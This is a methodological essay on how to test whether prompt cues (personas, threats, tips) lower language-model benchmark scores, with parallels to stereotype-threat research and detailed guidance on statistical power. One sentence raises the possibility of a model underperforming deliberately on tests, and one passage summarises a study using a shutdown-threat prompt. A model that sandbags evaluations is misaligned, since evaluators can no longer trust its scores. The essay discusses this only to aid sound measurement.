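Psychologists say a test has *measurement bias* if two people of equal ability can expect different scores because of something else, such as the instructions they read. *Stereotype threat and group differences in test performance* (2005) treats stereotype threat as a source of this bias and reports evidence of it in three experiments. On this view, the threat makes the test a worse measure of the student's ability.

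### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A *floor effect* occurs when a score is so near the bottom of a test's range that it can hardly fall further. A *ceiling effect* is the same problem at the top, where a person or model can lose some ability and still get nearly everything right. The table shows an invented model taking three tests with four options per question. On each test, the cue cuts the model's odds of knowing an answer by 40%, and the model guesses when it doesn't know.

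| | Hard test | Medium test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison prompt | 27.0% | 60.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompt with the cue | 26.2% | 50.8% | 95.1% |
| Fall in points | 0.8 | 9.2 | 1.9 |

A researcher who used only the hard test would probably conclude that the cue had no effect. Someone who compared all three tests might report that the cue works only at medium difficulty, although the model lost the same amount of ability each time. Comparing two models on one test can mislead in the same way. If a small model scores 60% and a large one 97%, an equal loss of ability lowers the small model's score by almost five times as many points. Before concluding that the cue affects large models less, researchers should compare the models on tests where each gets around 60% right.

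A ceiling can also make a score fall when the cue has no effect. Suppose researchers keep only the items that a model has just answered correctly with the comparison prompt, so that they can blame any later mistake on the cue. The model's starting score is then 100%. If it normally gets each of these items right on 80% of runs, its score will fall by about 20 points on the next run, even if they repeat the same prompt. Researchers can avoid this by using earlier runs to choose the items and then running both prompts again.

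### How a model can score lower without losing ability

A model's score can fall in at least five ways that don't involve any loss of ability:

- It refuses to answer.
- It plays a part, giving the answer it associates with the persona.
- It responds to the added text instead of the question.
- It reaches its length limit before it gives an answer.
- It gives a correct answer that the scoring program doesn't recognise.

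Refusals were common in the study by Gupta and colleagues. Most of GPT-OSS 20B's empty answers on Igbo culture occurred because the model reached the length limit. A cue that makes a model reason for longer can make it reach the limit before it answers, just as a student who checks every step of a maths test may run out of time. Most services that run models report when an answer stopped at the limit, so researchers can find these cases and rerun them with a higher limit.

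*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton School, includes a clear case of a model responding to the added text. Many people believe that models do better when users threaten them or offer them money, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said so about threats. The study tested this with five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. It used the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered each question 25 times with no added text and 25 times with each of eight additions, including a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars, a threat to kick a puppy, and a threat to report the model to HR.

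Overall, the threats and tips made no meaningful difference. Compared with the plain prompt, 5 of 40 differences were significant on GPQA Diamond and 10 of 40 on MMLU-Pro. If each test used the usual 5% level, chance would produce about four in total, so some of the 15 are probably real. But 14 of them involved the two Gemini models, and neither version of GPT-4o had any. One of the significant differences on GPQA was 4 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 6.5. The width of that interval suggests the study would usually have detected an effect of about 4 points in one model on that benchmark, but could have missed an effect of 1 or 2.

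The largest falls came from an addition written as an email from "Dan" to "Ethan". It asked Ethan to submit the question to the model, and warned that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Both Gemini models scored sharply lower with the email on MMLU-Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse on GPQA. When Meincke and colleagues examined the answers, they found that the model was responding to the email instead of answering the question, which is understandable because the email is addressed to somebody else and asks him to do something. The shorter threats, which left the question as the only thing to respond to, give little support to the idea that threatening to shut a model down makes it worse at engineering, although a graph of the scores with the email would have suggested this.

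The largest rise, almost 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro, is equally hard to interpret. The prompt told the model that it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and that it would receive a billion dollars for doing well. Any of these could have helped, and the reminder to check its work may have helped more than the story about the mother's illness.

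Meincke and colleagues also report that the additions changed accuracy on individual questions by up to 36 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some large differences are inevitable among hundreds of questions. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 runs will differ by at least 28 points about 6% of the time by chance. The same team's earlier report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), is more convincing on this point because it used 100 runs per question. Replacing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions by up to 60 points, far more than chance would produce. These changes went in both directions and cancelled out over the whole test.

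### When the scoring creates the effect

A correct answer can lose marks because the scoring program doesn't recognise it. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined how much of models' sensitivity to the wording of a prompt comes from such mistakes. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with 12 differently worded prompts for each, and scored most of the answers in two ways. The first was a conventional automatic method, which for multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and counts the option to which it assigns the highest probability. In the second, another language model was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

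The difference was dramatic for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With the automatic method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, so with the worst prompt it seemed to be guessing. With the judge, its average was 90% and the standard deviation between wordings was only half a point. (The paper also says that the judged scores covered a range of 17 points, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation. It may be a misprint for 1.7.)

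The judge wasn't necessary on MATH, a benchmark of maths problems, because the automatic method could recognise equivalent expressions and gave results about as stable as the judge's. For a study of a cue, the scoring mainly needs to accept a correct answer in whatever form the model gives it.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions with all 12 prompts, and the human verdicts closely matched the judge's. The researchers conclude that wording has minimal effect on whether answers are correct, which is fair for the average score but too strong for individual questions. On GPQA Diamond, the human verdict was the same across all 12 prompts for only 52% of these questions. As in the Wharton team's earlier report, wording changed many individual answers without changing the average much. A researcher who picks out only the questions where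 answers got worse can therefore make almost any wording look harmful.

A judge can introduce its own errors. It should not see the cue, which might affect its verdict too. If the answer itself reveals the persona ("As a woman, I would say C"), researchers can extract the final choice first and show the judge only that. They should also have people mark a sample of answers from each prompt, to check that the judge makes about the same number of mistakes for each prompt.

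The pass mark also matters, because the same small loss of accuracy can look like no effect under one standard and a large drop under another. The earlier Wharton report compares several standards, from getting a question right on most runs to getting it right on all 100. Suppose a cue lowers a model's accuracy on every question from 99% to 97%. If most runs have to be right, the model passes nearly every question with either prompt. If all 100 have to be right, it passes about 37% of questions with the comparison prompt and 5% with the cue.

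The choice of outcome can matter even more. Samancioglu (2025), in *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models*, reports that threats improved the "performance" of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini by as much as 1,336%, but that figure is an increase in formal language. The study's 11 measures cover features such as length, vocabulary and how certain the answer sounds, but not the share of correct answers. Threatened models may well write more, but that doesn't conflict with the Wharton finding that threats hardly change accuracy.

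The choice of outcome measure can also change the result in studies of people. Booth (2025), in *An Investigation of Stereotype Threat as an Insight into the Replication Crisis*, tested women on a computer task that measured how accurately they clicked on targets. The strength of the apparent effect varied across the four outcome measures she used. The Dutch result varied less. For girls, the effect was −0.05 after correcting for guessing, −0.07 for the number of correct answers and −0.03 for the share of attempted questions that were right.

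### Explanations for a fall in people's scores

Psychologists have looked for a *mediator* of stereotype threat, a step between the cue and the lower score. *Twenty Years of Stereotype Threat Research* (Pennington, Heim and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 45 experiments that tested 17 possible mediators. Anxiety is the obvious candidate. Several experiments found that self-reported anxiety didn't explain the effect, while others found that it explained part of the effect, or explained it only for women who were unsure of their ability in maths. People may not report their anxiety accurately, but physical measures also gave mixed results.

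Women under threat expected to do worse in one experiment and better in another, yet in both cases their expectations partly explained their lower scores. Pennington and colleagues conclude that no mediator has unequivocal support, and suggest that different kinds of threat may work in different ways. That may be true, but chance findings from small studies would produce a similar mixture of results. Pennington and colleagues also excluded articles that found no threat effect, so their review can't help show whether there is an effect to explain.

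The other leading explanation is that threat uses up *working memory*, the limited capacity to hold information in mind while working with it. In a typical test of working memory, people memorise words while checking whether equations are correct. Schmader and Johns found that women under threat remembered fewer words in such a test and then did worse in maths. *Toward a New Approach to Investigate the Role of Working Memory* (Piroelle, Abadie and Régner, 2022) describes the evidence from young adults as strong. The evidence from older adults, for whom the stereotype is usually about poor memory, is mixed. In one study, the threat lowered their recall of a word list but not their working memory.

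Piroelle and colleagues also criticise the measures, because researchers often report only how many words people remembered. Without checking how well people did on the equations, they can't tell how much capacity the whole task used. It is also unclear whether reduced working memory caused the lower maths scores, since the experimenters randomly assigned the threat but not the loss of working memory. A woman who stopped trying would do worse on both tasks, and the data would look much the same.

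### Explanations for a fall in a model's score

Researchers can examine a model more directly than a person, but none of the available methods settles the question alone.

The simplest way to find out why a score fell is *error coding*, which means sorting the answers into categories such as wrong, refused, off-topic, cut off and unreadable. The researchers define the categories in advance, and at least two people code a sample without knowing which prompt produced each answer. This works well for refusals and formatting problems but less well for role-play, because a model imitating a weak student can make mistakes that look exactly like genuine ones.

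A model's written reasoning can help explain why its score fell. A model that writes "a person like this wouldn't know the formula, so I'll choose B" is evidently playing a part. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned a whole program before refusing to write it, which suggests that it could have done the task. But written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer, so if it never mentions the persona, that is only weak evidence that the persona had no effect. Some companies also show users a summary instead of the full reasoning.

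A third method is to measure the model's internal activity, as in the study where a probe suggested that Llama 3.3 70B held the same information whatever the user's stated identity. Such a result supports the view that the model still has the knowledge. However, a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use when it answers. A probe can also fail when the cue is present just because the cue changes the internal activity in an irrelevant way. Outside researchers can use this method only on models whose internals are open.

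Language models are trained on text that includes papers and popular articles about stereotype threat. A model given the prompt "You are a woman about to take a difficult maths test that shows gender differences" may therefore recognise the experiment and produce the expected result. It might also write that it feels anxious. The prompt would have really changed the score, but the model would be imitating the published findings, and the change would not be evidence that anything like the human process had occurred.

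A partial check is to compare the famous version with an unfamiliar one, such as telling the model that it is left-handed and that left-handed people do badly on this test. If only the version about women lowers the score, the model may be reproducing the published results, or it may have learned the stereotype from other text. If both lower the score by the same amount, knowledge of the published experiments is a less likely explanation, though the model might still be doing badly because the prompt seems to imply that it should.

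A model might also underperform deliberately, and a lower score alone cannot distinguish this from the other explanations.

### An example with 200 items

Suppose a model answers 200 items once with each prompt, and its score falls from 80% to 68%. The researchers then code the answers.

| Result | Comparison prompt | Prompt with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 136 |
| Correct, but the program couldn't read it | 0 | 2 |
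| Wrong | 40 | 46 |
| Refused | 0 | 16 |

With the comparison prompt, the model had correctly answered all 16 of the refused items and both of the unreadable ones. Refusals therefore account for 8 of the 12 points lost, and a formatting error accounts for 1. The other 3 points come from a net increase of six wrong answers.

To check whether the cue reduced the model's ability, the researchers correct the formatting error and compare the 184 items that the model answered with both prompts. The model got 144 right with the comparison prompt (78.3%) and 138 right with the cue (75.0%). Suppose 16 items changed from right to wrong with the cue and 10 changed from wrong to right. If the cue made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 2.

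The researchers can conclude that the cue lowered the original score by 12 points, because chance alone would very rarely produce a fall that large (p ≈ 0.0004). They can also conclude that the cue made the model refuse more often and reduced the share of correct answers a reader would receive by 11 points. They can't tell whether it made the model worse at the task, because the data fit both no loss of ability and a loss of several points.

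The 16 refused items need another test because the cue might have affected the model's ability most on those items. The researchers could add "Please answer every question" to both prompts and run all 200 items again. If the model then answers 15 of the 16 correctly with the cue, it was able to answer nearly all the items it had refused. If it gets only 8 right with the cue but nearly all of them right with the comparison prompt, that is some evidence of a problem beyond the refusals.

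## Deciding how many questions, runs, prompts and models to use

Two hundred items were too few to show whether the cue in the last example made the model worse at the task. Many early experiments on stereotype threat were also too small. Before collecting data, researchers can calculate how large an effect a study is likely to detect.

### Why small studies of people misled

Suppose 44 people take a test, 22 with a cue and 22 without. *Knowing Is Half the Battle*, by Johns, Schmader and Martens, tested a similar number, 45 women. The *standard error* of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value. For d, with n people in each of two groups, it is roughly √(2/n), or 0.30 when n is 22. A result is significant when the estimate is more than about two standard errors from zero, so here the observed d must be above roughly 0.6 or below roughly −0.6. If the true effect is −0.2, a study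 of this size will get a significant result about one time in ten.

The significant results in the right direction would also average about −0.73, more than three times the true effect. A statistics blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), shows a similar exaggeration in a simulation with 10% power. With publication bias, readers will mainly see these exaggerated results.

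For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 is the margin needed for four out of five estimates to reach that threshold. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives a group size of about 15.7 divided by d squared. The formula gives 24 people per group for the d of 0.82 in the 2005 experiment, 392 for a d of 0.2 and 1,570 for a d of 0.1.

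Planning a study around a published effect is therefore risky. A team that assumed the true effect was 0.82 would recruit 24 people per group. If the true effect were 0.2, the team would fail to detect it nine times out of ten.

### The same items with and without the cue

Researchers can give a model every item with both prompts, and Miller recommends analysing the difference on each item instead of comparing two overall scores. Items that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, contribute nothing to the accuracy difference. The standard error therefore depends on the share of items whose correctness changes:

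> standard error = √((share of items that change − accuracy difference²) ÷ number of items)

Suppose a model answers 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond. With the cue, 22 answers change from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. About 20% of the answers have changed, and accuracy has fallen by 2 points. The standard error is √((0.20 − 0.02²) ÷ 198), or 3.2 points, so a difference must be at least 6.2 points to be significant. If the true fall is 2 points, the study has about a one in ten chance of detecting it, no better than the experiment with 44 people.

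The table shows how many items give 80% power with one run of each prompt.

| Share of items that change | True fall of 4 points | True fall of 2 points | True fall of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 970 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 480 | 1,950 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 970 | 3,900 | 15,700 |

Halving the fall in accuracy that a study is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of items it needs, so researchers need to choose the smallest effect of interest before they choose a benchmark. GPQA Diamond, for example, is far too small for a study of 2-point effects.

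An unpaired design, with different items for each prompt, needs many more items. If accuracy is about 80%, detecting a 2-point fall takes about 6,500 items per prompt, or 13,000 in all, compared with 3,900 in the paired design. Researchers also lose the advantage of pairing if they use the same items for both prompts but analyse the two scores as if they were unrelated. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that this makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large as it should be when accuracy is 50% and 10% of items change. With paired data on about 20,000 items, they could detect a fall as small as 0.3 points in one model, because just 4% of the answers had changed.

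It is hard to predict what share of answers will change, and a benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared models with compressed versions that are cheaper to run. Typically, 14% of answers changed on MMLU but only 5% on GPQA, although GPQA is harder. A cue may affect answers differently from compression, so a pilot with the actual prompts is a better guide.

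A pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many items a study needs. If 20% of 200 pilot items change, the true share could plausibly be between 14.5% and 25.5%, and a study would need between 2,800 and 5,000 items to detect a 2-point fall in accuracy. It makes sense to plan for the higher number. The pilot's accuracy difference is no use for planning, because it is as unreliable as any other small study's result.

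Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions on which a model's result rarely changes. They ran one model ten times over the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, and its result never changed on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions would still have shown most of the changes caused by compression. A study of a cue can also drop such questions, but its result will then apply only to the remaining ones, where the fall in points will usually look larger. The study could also miss effects on the dropped questions, because a cue could change results that don't vary by chance, for example by making the model refuse easy questions.

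These formulas rely on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, warns that such methods usually understate uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred items. If each prompt is run only once, an exact test on the items whose results changed avoids this problem, like the test used earlier for Poonia and Jain's data.

### What extra runs can and cannot do

An answer can change because the cue affected it or because the model happened to answer differently this time. Extra runs help with the second problem. Miller's formula for the number of items, with the same number of runs for each prompt and 80% power, is:

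> items needed = 7.85 × (variation between items + run noise ÷ runs per item) ÷ fall²

*Variation between items* is the variance of the cue's true effect across items. *Run noise* is the chance variance within an item, summed over the two prompts.

Researchers can measure run noise by comparing two independent samples of a model's answers to the same prompt. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and checks that the difference is about zero. Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning a model changed 1.3% of its results even at *temperature* zero, a setting meant to remove the randomness from its choice of words, and about 20% at a temperature of 0.3.

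Suppose 16% of results change when researchers repeat the same prompt and 20% change when they add the cue. If both prompts are equally noisy, run noise is 0.16 and variation between items is about 0.04. The table shows the effect of extra runs.

| Runs per item with each prompt | Standard error with 198 items | Items needed to detect a 2-point fall | Total answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 3,900 | 7,800 |
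| 5 | 1.9 points | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 1,100 | 22,000 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 points | 780 | – |

Ten runs help a lot, but with 198 items, even unlimited runs would not give 80% power for a fall smaller than about 4 points. Miller gives a similar example, also with 198 items, in which going from one run to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (One of the inputs contains an arithmetic slip. The corrected figures are about 12.9 and 6.8.)

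Recent studies seem to disagree about how much extra runs help. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and found that unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval for a model's score by at most 23%. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging over runs often helps greatly. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the smallest significant difference between two typical models was 11 points in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. Pairing the comparison and averaging each model's results over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

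Zhou and Wang disagree mainly because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues estimated the score of a single model, where most of the uncertainty came from some problems being much harder than others. A paired comparison removes most of that variation, so noise between runs makes up more of the remaining uncertainty. A study of a cue is a paired comparison of a model with itself, so Wang's result is more relevant.

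Whether to add runs or items depends on what each costs. Under a formula adapted from Zhou and colleagues for paired comparisons, the best number of runs per item is √[(run noise ÷ variation between items) × (cost of an item ÷ cost of running both prompts once)]. In the example above, the first ratio is 4, so if writing and checking a new item costs 25 times as much as running both prompts on it once, the best number is √(4 × 25), or 10. If thousands of good items are already available for free, it is best to run both prompts once on each.

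Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove run noise, because it can change the model's average score and can turn run noise into variation between items, which extra runs cannot reduce. For multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, he recommends using the probability the model gives to the correct option as the score, which removes run noise altogether. However, Hua and colleagues found that this scoring can make a model look far more sensitive to wording than it is.

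### Why runs are not independent observations

If researchers ran 20 items 100 times with each prompt, they would have 2,000 pairs of answers. Treating these as 2,000 separate items would give a standard error of 1.0 point in the example above. The correct figure is 4.5 points, because the study still has only 20 items, and the cue might affect another 20 quite differently. Lynch's test of the winter break idea was the extreme case, with 954 answers to a single task.

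In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) calls this mistake *pseudoreplication* and recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting every row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample for one measurement more than a hundredfold. In an earlier paper, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), Lin explains that the mistake is tempting because repeated answers may well be independent draws from one model, even though they are not like answers from different people.

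The remedy is to average the runs for each item and prompt, subtract one prompt's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error from these per-item differences. If the items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the group is the independent unit. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the groups tripled the standard error of a model's score. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most of his questions and likewise counted each question once.

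Using whole runs as the unit, however, can inflate d. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports values of d above 30 from three runs per condition. Average scores barely differed between runs in the same condition, so dividing by their standard deviation made d huge. The paper warns that this isn't a conventional effect size and notes that a paired test on its 5,000 individual problems would be stronger. In studies of models, a fall in percentage points is easier to interpret than d because it doesn't depend on how many answers went into each average.

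### Adding wordings and models

Testing more items cannot make up for testing only one wording of the cue. Suppose that giving a model a female persona lowers accuracy by an average of 2 points across wordings, but the true effects of individual wordings have a standard deviation of 3 points.

If researchers ignore the variation between wordings, adding items makes the problem worse, because the interval shrinks around the effect of the one wording. A 95% interval would contain the true average about 85% of the time with 198 items, 35% with 3,900 and 12% with 39,000. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in real data when the analysis ignored factors such as prompt wording and the choice of judge model.

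Researchers can test more wordings without collecting more answers. They can divide the 3,900 items at random between 30 wordings and run each item with its assigned wording's cue and the matching comparison prompt. The standard error for the average wording is then about 0.9 points, compared with 3.1 for a single wording. That gives about 60% power to detect a 2-point fall. Reaching 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.7, so the study would need more wordings, more items or both. With fewer than 18 wordings, adding items could not reduce the standard error that far.

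Each wording would have only 130 items in this design, so its result would have a standard error of nearly 4 points. Some wordings would look harmful, and others helpful, by chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns about an extreme version of this problem, in which researchers generate one answer per prompt and mistake random variation between runs for an effect of the prompt. Researchers need many more items per wording to identify the worst ones.

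The standard deviation of 3 points is invented, and a pilot should replace it with an estimate. Using newer or larger models may not eliminate the effect of wording. *Brittlebench* (2026), which separates this effect from task difficulty, found that wording mattered across tasks, model sizes and reasoning settings, and could change which model ranked higher.

The same reasoning applies to models, but researchers can rarely test enough of them. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five models as a description of those models only. Even twenty models would not be a random sample, since many share training data and methods. It is usually better to name the tested models in the claim, as in the one about "You are a woman.", which includes the names of all three.

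Averaging over named models also reduces the number of items needed. If 20% of answers change in each of the three models, with the same run noise as before, detecting an average fall of 2 points takes from 1,300 items, if the cue affects different items in each model, to 1,800, if it affects the same ones. But a fall in only one model may not show in the average, and detecting a 2-point fall in a single model still takes 3,900 items.

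### Why interactions need so much more data

Stereotype threat theory predicts an interaction between gender and the description of the test, which Stoevenbelt and colleagues looked for and did not find. Testing an interaction takes many participants. If a cue lowers women's scores by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment on women alone needs 392 women with the cue and 392 without it. To show that the cue hurts women more than men, researchers must add two groups of men and subtract the cue's effect on men from its effect on women.

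| Question | Effect to detect | People per group | Total people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cue lower women's scores? | 0.2 | 392 | 784 |
| Does it lower women's scores more than men's, if men lose nothing? | 0.2 | 785 | 3,140 |
| Does it lower women's scores more than men's, if men lose half as much? | 0.1 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

If men's scores don fall at all, the interaction is as large as the effect on women, but its estimate contains the noise of four groups instead of two. Each group therefore needs twice as many people, and there are twice as many groups, so the total sample is four times as large as in a study of women alone. If men's scores fall half as much as women's, the interaction is half the size, and detecting it takes four times as many people again, or sixteen times the original total.

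Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that if researchers add two groups of men without making the groups larger than in the original study, power falls from 80% to 51% even if the cue has no effect on the men. If men lose half as much as women, power falls to about 17%.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* reaches the same multiples but compares the interaction with the average effect over both groups. It calls sixteen a default for cases where the effect varies only moderately between groups. If the cue affects only one group, the interaction is twice the average effect, and estimating either one takes the same sample size.

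In studies of models, the number of items needed depends on the type of interaction. Showing that a cue lowers maths scores more than history scores requires different items for each subject, so the rule of four applies, and the study needs four times as many items as it would to detect the drop in maths alone. If maths scores fall by 2 percentage points, history scores don't fall and 20% of answers change in each subject, the study needs about 7,800 items per subject, or 15,700 in all.

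Comparing two personas requires far fewer items. The score with "You are a person." cancels out when the fall with "You are a man." is subtracted from the fall with "You are a woman.", so researchers can compare the scores with those two prompts directly on the same items. If 20% of answers change between the two personas, 3,900 items are enough to detect a 2-point difference.

### Showing that there is no meaningful effect

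A nonsignificant result from 198 items is weak evidence of no effect, since that study would usually miss a 2-point fall. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin, normally the smallest effect of interest. They then usually run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall at least as large as the margin and the other to rule out a rise that large. If both are significant at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin in either direction. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

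If 20% of answers change, an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points can't pass with 198 items. The 90% interval would extend 5.2 points on each side of the estimate, too wide to fit within the margin even if the two scores were identical. An 80% chance of passing takes about 4,300 items if the true difference is zero, and about 12,400 if the cue lowers accuracy by 1 point, because the true difference is then only 1 point from the margin. A study of people with a margin of d = 0.2 and no true effect needs about 430 people per group for the same chance.

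Singh's tables underestimate how many items equivalence tests need. The formula accounts for the chance of failing only one of the two tests, but a study can fail either. The listed sample sizes therefore give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%, and reaching 80% requires nearly 40% more items. For MMLU with a 2-point margin and a typical share of changes, that means about 3,000 items instead of 2,164.

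Testing a claim that accuracy falls by at least 2 points requires only half of this procedure, because a rise would also contradict the claim. Under the earlier rule, the claim fails if the whole 95% interval lies above −2 points. If the cue has no effect, a study with 3,900 items has an 80% chance of producing such an interval. The same study also has an 80% chance of a significant result if the fall is exactly 2 points.

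The margin is a judgement, and researchers have justified it in different ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight low-fidelity models with one another, because they scored 30 to 48 points below a high-fidelity group. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations, and argued that human raters typically disagree by more than that. Both also reported results for other margins, so readers can apply their own standard.

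Neither reason would be enough for a widely used product like the tutoring program mentioned earlier. A 3-point fall there could do a lot of harm even if it were smaller than the disagreement between two raters.

Researchers also have to choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find one that their data would pass. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited had stated a margin in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margins that its data would pass, but treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be. For one result, with 128 observations, the estimate was −0.09 standard deviations and the smallest passing margin was 0.17. The data rule out an effect of 0.17 or more, but they don't establish whether a smaller effect would matter.

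## Fixing the analysis before the data are seen

Researchers who have fixed a margin and a sample size can still choose how to analyse the scores. In experiments on women and maths, researchers who adjusted the scores for earlier test results found an effect of stereotype threat far more often than those who didn't.

### Adjusting for earlier test results

The adjustment estimates how each group would have scored if their earlier results had been the same. Suppose the Black students in an experiment have an average SAT score of 600 and the white students 650, and each additional 50 SAT points predicts a score 5 percentage points higher on the new test. To compare everyone at an SAT score of 625, researchers add 2.5 percentage points to the Black students' average on the new test and subtract 2.5 from the white students'. The figures in the table are invented.

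| | SAT score | Actual score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black students, with the cue | 600 | 42% | 44.5% |
| Black students, without the cue | 600 | 50% | 52.5% |
| White students, with the cue | 650 | 55% | 52.5% |
| White students, without the cue | 650 | 55% | 52.5% |

The cue lowered Black students' scores by 8 points, both actual and adjusted. Without the cue, Black and white students had level adjusted scores, which means that those with the same SAT score did equally well. But white students were still 5 points ahead on actual scores, so a gap between the groups remained.

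Many writers have wrongly concluded from Steele and Aronson's adjusted scores that removing stereotype threat eliminated the gap between Black and white students. In their second study, the white students' average SAT score was 655 and the Black students' was 603. Tomeh and Sackett (2022), in *On the Continued Misinterpretation of Stereotype Threat as Accounting for Black-White Differences*, searched 2,065 articles from 2005 to 2019, starting with the most cited of each year, and found 150 that described the 1995 results in detail. The 56 articles that only compared Black students with one another were all correct. Of the 94 that compared Black and white students, 59 (63%) stated or implied the wrong conclusion. An earlier review, which Sackett and two colleagues published in 2004, had found this mistake in 91% of journal articles. Among the articles that cited the 2004 review, 35% still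 made the mistake, about half the rate among those that didn't cite it.

The adjustment also matters to the debate over whether the cue works at all. Stoet and Geary (2012), in *Can Stereotype Threat Explain the Gender Gap in Mathematics Performance and Achievement?*, looked for experiments that could have replicated the 1999 result on women and maths. To qualify, a study had to give men and women a maths test and assign them at random to a threat or no-threat condition. The predicted interaction appeared in 11 of 20 articles on adults. It appeared in 8 of the 10 that adjusted for an earlier maths score, but in only 3 of the 10 that did not. The average effect on women was −0.61 in the adjusted studies and −0.17, not significantly different from zero, in the others. The eight adjusted studies that found the interaction included the 2005 experiment that Stoevenbelt and colleagues later failed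 to replicate.

Stoet and Geary argue that adjusting for earlier scores confounds the results, because stereotype threat may already have lowered women's earlier scores. This is a good objection to comparing adjusted scores between women and men, but a weaker explanation for the larger effect among women in the adjusted studies, because random assignment should give women with and without the cue similar earlier scores on average. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation of the adjusted scores does make d larger, but if earlier and new scores correlate at 0.7, it would only change d from −0.17 to about −0.24. The adjusted studies may have differed in other ways, or some researchers may have adjusted their scores because the unadjusted result was disappointing.

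Adjusting makes sense because small groups often differ by luck. If the students with the cue happened to have SAT scores 40 points lower than the rest, then in the example above they would be expected to score 4 points lower on the test even if the cue did nothing. But because both analyses are defensible, a researcher can run both and report whichever is significant. With the same correlation of 0.7, this raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 8%. Other choices raise it further. Stoet and Geary found articles that reported a significant result for one measure, such as the percentage correct, in the main text and put a nonsignificant result for another measure of the same data in a footnote.

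### Many tests and one significant result

A study of a model offers even more opportunities of this kind, because researchers can easily test a cue on dozens of datasets. Suppose a cue has no effect, and researchers test it on 24 independent datasets at the usual two-sided 5% level. Each dataset then has a 2.5% chance of a significant fall. The chance that none shows one is 0.975^24, or about 54%, so the chance that at least one does is about 46%.

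| Datasets with a significant fall, out of 24 | Chance if the cue has no effect |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 46% |
| At least 2 | 12% |
| At least 3 | 2% |
| At least 12 | Less than one in a trillion |

A drop on at least one dataset is therefore weak evidence, although Gupta and colleagues used that standard to count biased personas. For a few personas, they found drops on most datasets, which is very strong evidence that something lowered the scores. The exact odds assume that the datasets are independent, but a fault in the scoring program could lower the scores on all 24 at once.

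The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 24 tests, a p-value has to be below about 0.002. This protects against false positives, but it would reduce a study's power from 80% to about 39%. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. Researchers order the p-values from smallest to largest, then compare the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05.

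If the claim is about performance in general, a single test of the average drop across all 24 datasets is better than either correction, because it uses all the data and needs no correction itself. But researchers have to name it as the main test beforehand, or it becomes one more analysis to choose from.

### What preregistration can and cannot do

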